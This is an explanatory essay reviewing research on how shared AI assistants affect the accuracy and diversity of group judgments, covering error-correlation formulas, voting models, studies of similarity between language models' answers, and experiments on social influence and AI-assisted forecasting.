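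Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, use the same kind of personal weight in a more elaborate model. People repeatedly average the beliefs of those around them with the output of an AI system, which keeps retraining on what people believe. Everyone eventually converges on a single belief with or without the AI, so prediction diversity ends at zero in both cases and can't distinguish them. Acemoglu and colleagues instead compare the final belief with the average of everyone's original information. They prove that if the system retrains too quickly, essentially no weighting of its training data improves the final belief across a range of plausible social networks, because the system keeps learning from opinions it has already shaped. With slow enough retraining, such weightings exist. Replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes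 learning worse on at least one topic.

### From one question to many

On a single question, the assistant's error may happen to offset the group's error or add to it. To tell whether an assistant harms a group in general, we need to look at errors over many questions.

Page's formula for expected error, given in the first section, does this:

E[(c − θ)²] = B² + (1/n)Var + ((n − 1)/n)Cov

The formula follows from expanding the square of the average error. This gives the squares of the n individual errors and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, all divided by n². If nobody is biased, the squares average to variances over many questions and the products to covariances. Any consistent error in the group's average adds B². An assistant that is 20 too low on every question contributes to the bias, while one that is 20 too low on half the questions and 20 too high on the other half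 contributes to the covariance.

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, credit the formula to Ueda and Nakano's work on machine learning in 1996, and point out that Markowitz used an equivalent one in 1952 to analyse investment portfolios. An investor who holds many shares is still exposed if they all tend to fall together. Brown and colleagues also show how the formula relates to the diversity prediction theorem. Averaged over many questions, the terms of the theorem become

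average individual error = B² + Ω

prediction diversity = Ω − [(1/n)Var + ((n − 1)/n)Cov]

Here Ω is the members' average variance plus a term for how much their long-run average estimates differ from one another. It appears in both lines and cancels when we subtract one from the other. Diversity is therefore an unreliable guide to the accuracy of the group's average. A high Ω raises diversity without improving that accuracy, while a low covariance raises both.

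If everyone has the same error variance, σ², and every pair has the same correlation, ρ, then without bias the formula becomes

(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The average of k independent people would have an expected squared error of σ²/k. Setting this equal to the expected squared error for n people with correlated errors and solving for k gives the formula for effective crowd size from the first section, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For any positive ρ, this approaches 1/ρ as n grows and never exceeds it. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies a more general form of the problem for normally distributed errors and describes the upper limits as remarkably low.

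An assistant raises ρ because it adds the same error to everyone's estimate. Suppose that 100 people have independent, unbiased errors with a variance of 900, so that a typical miss is about 30. The assistant's errors are also unbiased and independent of theirs, with a variance of 400, and w is 0.5. Each person's new error is half their own plus half the assistant's. Its variance is 225 + 100 = 325, and the 100 from the assistant is shared by everyone. The error correlation therefore rises from 0 to 100/325, or about 0.31.

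The first row of the next table shows the result. In the other two rows, the people's errors already had a correlation of 0.2 before they consulted the assistant, perhaps because they had all read the same newspapers. In the last row, the assistant has learned from those newspapers too. Its error variance is still 400, but 180 of that comes from the error the people already shared.

| People's own errors | Assistant's errors | Average individual error | Prediction diversity | Effective crowd size | Collective error |
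|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separate from theirs | 900 → 325 | 891 → 223 | 100 → 3.2 | 9 → 102 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | Separate from theirs | 900 → 325 | 713 → 178 | 4.8 → 2.2 | 187 → 147 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | Include their shared error | 900 → 415 | 713 → 178 | 4.8 → 1.8 | 187 → 237 |

Diversity falls by three-quarters in every row because w is 0.5. In the last two rows, it starts at the same value and falls to the same value, yet the group improves in one and gets worse in the other. The difference depends on whether the assistant makes the mistakes that people were already making, and you can't tell this from the spread of their answers to one question.

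The effective crowd size can also fall while the group becomes more accurate. In the middle row it falls by more than half because it is measured in people as reliable as the group's current members, who are each much more reliable than before. Researchers who report a fall in effective crowd size should also report the change in individual error.

For independent people, the model also shows how large a group must be before the assistant does harm. The group's average is better with the assistant only if

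n < (2 − w)σ² / (wτ²)

where τ² is the assistant's error variance. With the numbers above the limit is 6.75, so the assistant helps groups of six or fewer and harms larger ones. If it were ten times as accurate, with a variance of 40, it would help groups of up to 67. A small committee and a large forecasting crowd could therefore use the same assistant in the same way, and only the committee would benefit. Real crowds reach this limit later than the formula suggests, or never, because their members' errors are rarely independent to begin with.

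*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that when many people consult a few models, the crowd's effective diversity falls from N independent minds to k model outputs, where k is perhaps three to five. This would be exactly true only if people copied the models, but in a large crowd it is nearly true even when w is 0.5, because people's own errors mostly cancel. In the first row, the assistant accounts for 100 of the collective error of 102.

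Using several assistants would reduce the collective error. If the 100 people in the first row split equally among four assistants with independent errors, it would be about 27 instead of 102. If the assistants' errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 65. The gain in practice depends on how strongly the errors of real models are correlated, which researchers have measured.

### Votes and rankings

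When people vote yes or no, they can't move part of the way towards the assistant. They either adopt its answer or keep their own. Researchers on Condorcet's jury theorem have long modelled this with an "opinion leader", an outside adviser who doesn't vote but whom each voter copies with probability π. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works out the correlation that such a leader creates. Once the leader has made a choice, the voters are independent of one another, so any covariance between two votes must come from the leader. It equals

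π²p̂(1 − p̂)

where p̂ is the probability that the leader is right. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is simply π². A crowd whose members copy an assistant three times in ten would have a correlation of 0.09.

Karge also uses an earlier theorem to show how much copying a large group can tolerate. Let Δp be the margin by which voters, left to themselves, are more likely to choose the right option than a wrong one. The majority is still almost certain to be right in a large enough group if

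π < Δp / (1 + Δp)

To see why, suppose that each voter would answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time alone, so that Δp is 0.2 and the limit is one in six. When the assistant is wrong, a voter is right only if they judge correctly without copying it, which has a probability of 0.6(1 − π). This stays above one half as long as π is below one in six. Above that limit, copying makes the majority of a large group wrong whenever the assistant is wrong.

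For example, the 101 independent voters in the previous section were each right 60 per cent of the time, and their majority was right about 98 per cent of the time. If π is 0.3 and the assistant they copy is right 90 per cent of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 60 to 69 per cent. But the majority is right only about 90 per cent of the time, because it almost always matches the assistant's answer.

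If π is below the limit, the majority's accuracy can approach certainty as the crowd grows, even though the votes are correlated. With averages, any shared error remains in the result however large the crowd is. *Odds Law* uses the same formula to give the effective crowd size for votes and for estimates, but for votes this size describes only how much the share of votes varies from question to question. It doesn't give the probability that the majority is right, since a small shared error need not change the winner.

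*When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, extends the approach to people who rank several options, such as possible diagnoses. Each member of a panel makes a ranking, sees the AI's ranking, and then either adopts the AI's top choice, with probability π, or keeps their own. The option with the most first places wins. In the paper's example, 50 people choose among three options and are 30 percentage points more likely to favour the right one than either wrong one. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time. The paper's theorem guarantees that the panel succeeds with a probability of at least 0.789 without the AI, and at least 0.827 when π is 0.05.

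Putting larger values of π into the formula gives 0.818 at 0.1 and 0.748 at 0.2, so the lower bound on the panel's chance of success rises with a little influence and falls with more. The actual chance may be well above this bound and need not rise and fall with it. The model also includes only first choices and assumes that everyone is equally likely to copy the AI. For example, it would not show whether a panel of doctors who agree on the most likely diagnosis had lost all variety in their second choices.

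People often see others' judgments before making their own. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models users who judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression and sees both an AI's verdict and all earlier judgments. If the AI is at least as accurate as a user's own impression, a perfectly rational first user follows it whatever their impression is. The next user learns nothing new from that judgment and is in the same position, so everyone follows the AI, and a thousand matching judgments provide no more evidence than the AI's verdict alone.

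Deferring to the AI can be worse than giving it less weight than it deserves. Suppose private impressions are right 70 per cent of the time. If users treat the AI as weaker evidence than their own impression, the crowd settles on the truth about 89 per cent of the time when the AI is right and 62 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If they defer to the AI, the figures are 100 and 0 per cent. Lu and colleagues calculate that deferring is better only if the AI is right more than about 84.5 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, a crowd that discounts it would be right about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a crowd that defers to it.

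Real users defer to the AI less than the model's rational users do. Lu and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment with 480 sequences of judgments, in which the AI was right 75 per cent of the time and participants' own impressions were barely better than chance. The average participant gave the AI about half as much weight as their own impression, though a minority gave it more. In simulations, showing different users different AI verdicts helped the crowd stay informative.

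### People who overlook what the assistant shares with them

Agreement with an assistant is reassuring only if the assistant reached its answer independently. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much disagreement to expect among independent advisers. If 20 advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent about 61 per cent of the time. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated advisers with correlated errors, disagreement became rarer and unanimous wrong answers became more common. Someone who takes unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be most reassured by the panels whose members are least independent.

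*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who consults a single assistant. Each knows some of the available evidence, and λ is the fraction of the assistant's evidence that the person already has. The person overlooks this overlap and so counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

The model measures information by its precision, which is one divided by the error variance. Let τ_0 be the precision of what was known beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the assistant's, and let T be their sum. The person's expected squared error with the assistant is

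1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

and without it 1/(τ_0 + τ_H). The second term in the expression above is the cost of the overlap. If λ is below one half, the assistant always helps, however weak it is. If λ is above one half, it helps only if its precision exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

Suppose that τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and that the person already has 70 per cent of the assistant's evidence. Without the assistant, the person's expected squared error is 0.5.

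| Assistant's precision | Person with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.514 | 0.714 |
| 1.0 | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| 1.2 | 0.477 | 0.455 |

The weakest assistant makes the person's answer slightly worse. With the middle one, the combined answer is better than either the person's or the assistant's alone. The strongest also improves the person's answer, but its own answer is better than the combination. If λ were above 0.75, the combination would never be better than both individual answers. A perfectly rational person would account for the overlap and could never do worse by seeing the assistant's answer, so all the harm in this model comes from double counting.

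Amin and colleagues consider only one person, but the last row of the earlier table shows how the same overlap can affect a crowd. In that row, the assistant repeats an error that the group already shares. Everyone gives extra weight to the evidence they have in common, and averaging their answers can't remove that extra weight. They also become too confident. With the middle assistant, the person believes that their expected squared error is 1/T, or 0.333, when it is 0.489. Anyone who combined the group's estimates by giving more weight to the most confident members would be relying on that mistake.

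## How alike the answers of different AI models are

How much a group gains by using several assistants instead of one depends on how correlated the assistants' errors are. As the previous section showed, four assistants with independent errors help a crowd far more than four whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Studies of model outputs suggest that real models are closer to the second case, but these studies measure similarity in different ways, and only some compare models with people.

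### Questions with a known answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

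| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would by chance. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

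Agreement above chance doesn't prove that models learned their mistakes from a common source. Both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others because those options are more plausible, and the study doesn't include people's answers to the same questions for comparison. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to correct.

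Choosing models from different developers seems to make their answers only a little more independent. On Helm, two models from the same developer agree on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different developers. Accuracy makes a larger difference. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different developers agree on their errors about 60 per cent of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation above average. People who each choose the best model from a different company therefore tend to get models whose errors are unusually alike. This may be partly because strong models miss only the hardest questions, where one wrong option can be especially plausible.

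Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used the models' ratings, about 20 per cent got none, roughly as many as if only five or six employers had chosen at random. Some of these applicants may simply have been unsuitable. In a related simulation, employers who used the latest model from each company recruited better applicants than employers who used a random mix of models. The latest models' ratings were more alike, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

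*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI model that mark other systems' work, language models and decision models. The two kinds made correlated errors, and this remained true for each vendor's more capable versions.

People also share mistakes, so the models' figures are more informative when compared with human ones. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked 18 models to judge whether news headlines were genuine, a task taken from an earlier experiment with people. Half the headlines were real. In the other half, researchers had swapped the social group, so that a headline about men feeling better off than women became one about women feeling better off than men.

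Abels and Lenaerts measured how alike two judges were with the Q-statistic, which we can write as

Q = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

Here r is the odds that the second judge is right when the first is right, divided by the odds that the second is right when the first is wrong. Q is 0 if the two judges' successes are independent, and 1 if one of them is always right when the other is. The average Q was 0.855 for pairs of models, 0.387 for pairs of people and 0.548 in mixed groups. These averages correspond to an r of about 13 for models and 2.3 for people.

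The average model judged 61 per cent of headlines correctly and the average person 55 per cent. At those accuracies, the Q-statistics imply error correlations of roughly 0.55 between models and 0.2 between people. Under the formula for effective crowd size, eight models would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and eight people to about 3.3. These conversions are rough because they treat every pair as if it were the average pair.

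Averaging improved people's accuracy only slightly more than models'. Averaging eight people's judgments raised accuracy from 55 to 61.1 per cent, and averaging eight models' raised it from 61 to 65.2 per cent. Mixed groups of people and models did best when the models had high scores on a standard test, reaching 67.8 per cent, compared with 65.4 per cent for groups of such models alone. Averaging did not remove the models' shared prejudices. When judging genuine headlines, all but one of the models gave significantly more credence to good news about white people than to good news about African Americans, and their average had the same bias.

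### Forecasts and predictions

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied which models to consult when limited to five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, four general-purpose models, and a fifth model with extra training in forecasting. They scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one.

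The best combination consisted of two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Aitchison and colleagues removed each model in turn and found the best combination of the rest. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6 points, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other general-purpose models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable, so two people who each consulted one of them would have gained little from comparing forecasts.

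These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same questions on which they scored it. They did not calculate confidence intervals. They measured diversity by how far apart the forecasts were, regardless of the outcome, which is closer to prediction diversity than to error correlation, so a model that produced random numbers would also look diverse. They explained their results with Krogh and Vedelsby's equation, but they used the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and a logarithmic score. Wood and colleagues showed that the exact equation for a logarithmic score requires a geometric mean, so Krogh and Vedelsby's equation is only an approximate guide here.

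Douven distinguishes the two kinds of diversity more carefully. His study tests 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions and counts a model as diverse if its squared errors are only weakly correlated with those of the other models. No forecast can overshoot the outcome of a yes-or-no question, because the outcome is scored as 0 or 1 and a probability can't fall outside that range. All the models therefore err in the same direction, and a model's diversity depends on whether it makes its large errors on the same questions as the others.

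We can't tell from the spread of the forecasts whether two models make their larger errors on the same event. Suppose that two events both happen, and that one model gave them probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent. If a second model gave them 50 and 90 per cent, the two models made their larger errors on different events. If it gave them 50 and 10 per cent, both models made their larger error on the second event. The forecasts are 40 points apart on each event in either case, so prediction diversity is the same.

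Douven's results also go beyond what the theorem covers. His statistical model for combining the forecasts gave nine of the 15 language models negative weights, so if one of those nine raised its probability, the combined forecast went down. A language model that is wrong in a distinctive way can be useful when it is weighted negatively, but prediction diversity can't measure this benefit because Krogh and Vedelsby's equation applies only to averages with positive weights.

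It is less clear how much of the improvement came from complementary errors. The simplest useful formula that Douven found subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a new probability. On the 94 questions that postdate the models' training, it had a Brier score of 0.243, compared with 0.313 for the average of all 15 models. But this formula can only produce probabilities between about 27 and 73 per cent, and answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from avoiding extreme probabilities.

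*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. The participants predicted which characteristics of an academic paper, such as the share of women among its authors, would be associated with whether it discussed racial or gender inequality. Some tasks covered single characteristics, and others covered how pairs of characteristics combined. Li and colleagues scored the predictions against patterns that a machine-learning analysis had found in a large set of papers. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement, and 0 meant no better than chance.

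| Task | Average person | Average model | People's combined prediction | Models' combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial inequality, single characteristics | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender inequality, single characteristics | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Racial inequality, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |

In the remaining task, on pairs of characteristics and gender inequality, the average person and the average model both did about as well as chance. In the other three tasks, combining predictions raised the score by 0.15 to 0.22 for people and by 0.06 to 0.13 for models. On single characteristics, people's combined predictions still scored higher than the models' when Li and colleagues compared groups of equal size. The difference between people's and models' combined predictions was statistically significant only in the first row of the table.

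With squared error, the gain from averaging equals prediction diversity by definition. Li and colleagues used a different score, so they could test whether the two were related. They measured prediction diversity and error diversity separately, and groups with more of either tended to gain more. Human groups had more of both than model groups in all four tasks, and were 86 per cent more diverse on average. In the third row, however, the models' combined prediction scored higher even though it gained less from averaging, because the average model was much more accurate than the average person.

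### Open-ended answers

For tasks with no right answer, such as writing a slogan, researchers compare the texts themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, getting 50 answers to each request from each model, and used embeddings to calculate how similar the answers were. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

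When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of phone cases, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

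Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used answers provided by Jiang and colleagues to calculate the similarity of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, about 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8. The models' answers do cluster, but much of their similarity comes from answering the same request.

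Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver, but in the larger set of answers they shared, 90 per cent used the river and only 3 per cent used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for similar metaphors, and 80 per cent of the answers used the river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

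Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people and found that the models' answers varied much less. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, the study gave 22 models and 102 people three standard tests of verbal creativity: listing unusual uses for everyday objects, writing chains of associated words, and naming ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. The average model did about as well as the average person, or slightly better, on most of the tasks. But the models' answers were more alike than people's on all three, and models from the same company gave especially similar answers. The gap remained after Wenger and Kenett accounted for differences in how models and people structured their answers.

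These are short word tasks, but Li and colleagues found a similar difference in longer texts, the theories their participants wrote to explain the patterns they predicted. Measured by embeddings, two people's theories were on average about 2.2 times as far apart as two models' theories. In every task, an automatic clustering method placed at least 92 per cent of the models' theories in a dense central group, and at most 32 per cent of people's. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the models' theories. The models' theories were two to three times as long as people's, and a shared style may have made their ideas look more alike than they were.

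A single assistant may still give people varied information if they ask it in different ways. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 models. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, broke the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the effective number of claims, which is how many equally common claims would be as varied as the actual mixture. This averaged 2,621 per topic for GPT-5, the most varied model, and 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search. They consider the Google figure an underestimate.

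Google's search results were therefore at least 18.7 per cent more varied than GPT-5's answers. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5's answers were at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google's results, but by the same figures they were about 16 per cent less varied.

Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Small models' answers had about 24 per cent more variety than those of medium-sized models, and large models' answers had about 20 per cent less. Giving a model web pages to draw on raised the variety of its answers by about 70 per cent on average. Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims in the answers were true, so some of the added variety may be errors.

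The improvement in newer models doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models have more similar errors. Wright and colleagues measured variety within each model's answers, and two models can each give varied answers drawn from the same range of claims. The models also seem to share a slant on some topics. When Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones for five countries, and significantly less for none.

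### Causes and possible remedies

The most common explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Wenger told Dolan that most models learn from "roughly the same data", because developers collect it from the internet. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that most models have similar internal designs, learn by predicting the next word, and then go through similar further training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some developers may also have trained their models on text that other models had produced. They note that companies keep the details of training secret, which makes these explanations hard to test. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models with the same underlying architecture agreed on their errors about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs did, which fits the idea that shared components matter.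 But agreement was well above chance even between models with different developers and architectures.

Training on human preferences may narrow the range of answers further. Developers typically train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one higher, training will make the other rarer. When several companies' reward models give similar scores, their assistants may converge on the same answer.

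Jiang and colleagues looked for such errors by collecting 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. Reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of this drop is expected, because a correlation usually weakens when the things compared differ less. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a single model's repeated answers varied less if it had received preference training. Neither result shows how much of the similarity between different companies' models comes from this training.

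Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should use training to preserve variety, so that users don't have to adjust settings themselves. For example, developers could reward a model for answers that are both good and different from its other answers to the same request. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that changed training algorithms or used more varied training text, but they didn't test such methods. Even if a diversity reward worked, it might not make different companies' models less alike, since each could learn to produce the same wider range of answers. On numerical questions, a model whose answers vary more at random would give its users more prediction diversity but wouldn't correct its consistent errors.

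Schaeffer and colleagues object that the evidence doesn't show that training has to change, because better prompts might be enough. Telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, made their answers more varied as measured by embeddings. Among the answers that expressed a clear idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

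Other attempts to make the answers more varied have had similarly limited success. When Wenger and Kenett raised the setting that controls a model's randomness, the answers became more varied but soon turned into nonsense. Telling models to be bold and original made individual answers slightly more original, but different models' answers remained similar. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts designed to steer models away from obvious ideas. Some made individual ideas more novel, but the models still proposed similar solutions, most of which involved digital technology.

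## Experiments on questions with a right answer

The similarity of different companies' models affects a group only if people act on the models' advice, and experiments can show how much they do. Questions with a known answer suit the theorem best because researchers can calculate all three of its terms before and after people receive advice. Experiments with AI often report only individual accuracy, or individual and group accuracy but not diversity. The experiment that comes closest to measuring all three terms did not involve AI.

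### When people see one another's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) divided 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006, and answered each question in five rounds. After each round, students saw the group's average on two of the questions, everybody's estimates on another two, and nothing about the others' answers on the remaining two. They earned money for each estimate within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with the group.

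A few wild guesses dominated the ordinary averages. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the students' first estimates averaged 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore replaced each estimate with the logarithm of its ratio to the true value. On this scale, twice the true value and half the true value are equally wrong, and the average corresponds to the geometric mean, which was 132 for population density. The theorem also holds for logarithms. Lorenz and colleagues reported prediction diversity and collective error for each round, and the sum of the two is the average individual error.

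Diversity fell sharply when students saw the average or the full list of answers, but collective error barely changed. Neither diversity nor error changed much in the groups that saw no other answers. Seeing other people's answers also made students more confident and left the truth nearer the edge of the range of estimates. When the estimates were ranked, a range centred on the middle had to extend about one person further on each side to include the truth than in the groups that saw no other answers.

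Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students had improved their own estimates and earned more as a result. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, used the theorem to show that the two findings are compatible. If collective error stays the same, a fall in diversity lowers average individual error by the same amount. For example, if collective error stays at 0.4 while diversity falls from 2 to 0.5, average individual error falls from 2.4 to 0.9.

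The dispute is therefore about what to call the result. Someone who used only the group's average was no worse off after the students exchanged information, so "undermine" is a strong word. Rauhut's case is better for people who judge a group's uncertainty by the spread of its opinions. After the exchange, they would have seen a narrow range of confident answers around an average no more accurate than before.

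Collective error even fell slightly when students saw the average, for a reason specific to these questions. The geometric mean was too low on all six, while the ordinary average students were shown was far too high, so students who moved towards it moved towards the truth at first. With the pooled figures for population density, moving 11 per cent of the way on the logarithmic scale would have made the geometric mean exactly right, and moving more than 22 per cent would have made it less accurate than before. Whether an assistant's answer helps a group depends on the same cancellation of errors.

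*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a similar view with a computer model that reproduced the results of an earlier experiment. It concluded that whether social influence helps or harms crowds is an ill-defined question, because the answer depends on how accurate and diverse the group is at the start.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tested this idea on data from four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. They asked whether a group's average improved after its members communicated, and whether this depended on how the first estimates were distributed. When the first estimates roughly followed a symmetrical bell curve, groups did better if everyone had similar influence. When a few estimates were enormous, groups did better if some members had much more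 influence than others. This is because a few wildly wrong estimates can greatly distort a plain average, and a highly influential member, who is unlikely to have made one of them, reduces their effect.

An assistant that everyone consults is about as central as an influence can be. By this reasoning, it should help most on questions where people don't know the right order of magnitude, and do the most harm where their errors already cancel out. But the central figure in the model is a randomly chosen member of the group, and an assistant may be better or worse informed than such a person.

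*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* found that people follow a single average of others' estimates substantially more than a list of the same estimates, and that individual accuracy improves more than collective accuracy. An assistant usually gives one answer, so people may rely on it more than they would on several conflicting opinions.

Influence through discussion can be useful. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* reports that the evidence on social influence is mixed, but that in some experiments, small groups discussed a question until they agreed, and the average of their answers was significantly better than that of a large independent crowd.

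### Shared advice and what only people know

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem with AI advice in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In their experiments, advice made people's choices more accurate and more alike, but it reduced each person's "unique human knowledge", meaning what they know that the AI does not. When the researchers used the experimental data to simulate groups of people, the groups with AI advice performed far worse than those without it.

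An invented example shows how both results can be true at once. Three people answer ten questions and take a majority vote. The AI is right on questions 1 to 7 and wrong on 8 to 10.

| | Questions 1 to 7 | Questions 8 to 10 | Average individual score | Majority's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Two of the three people are right on each | Two of the three people are right on each | 6.7 | 10 |
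| With advice | All three are right on each | One of the three is right on each | 8 | 7 |

With the AI's advice, everyone gets the first seven questions right. Each person loses one of their two correct answers on the last three, but still ends up with more correct answers than before. The majority now gives the AI's answer to every question, so it can't be more accurate than the AI.

The theorem's terms don't apply directly here, because each answer is either right or wrong. The measure called unique human knowledge counts a person's disagreement with the AI only when the person is right, so it is closer to a measure of error correlation than of spread.

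Fügener and colleagues found that personalised advice worked well for both individuals and simulated groups. Suppose the AI in the example advised each person only on the questions they would otherwise get wrong. Everyone would then score nine, and the majority would again be right on all ten. A real system would have to predict which questions those are, and the benefit would depend on how accurate its predictions were.

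People may also lose unique knowledge before they form an opinion. Michael Freeman and Liang Xinyu studied radiologists assessing chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and to patients' clinical histories. According to INSEAD Knowledge, radiologists who saw the AI's predictions worked just as actively but paid less attention to the clinical history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. In the earlier model, people consult the assistant after making their own estimates. If the advice also changes which evidence they look at, the loss is larger than in the model.

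### Forecasts made with a language model

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether talking with a language model has the same effect on forecasters. They recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and analysed results from the 991 who passed an attention check and used the assistant. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar's value in roubles, the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean and the computing power of the Bitcoin network.

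One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the habits of exceptionally good forecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group used DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, instructed not to give forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues measured each person's absolute error, removed the most extreme 5 per cent at each end, and divided by the control group's standard deviation to make the questions comparable.

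| Error (lower is better) | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
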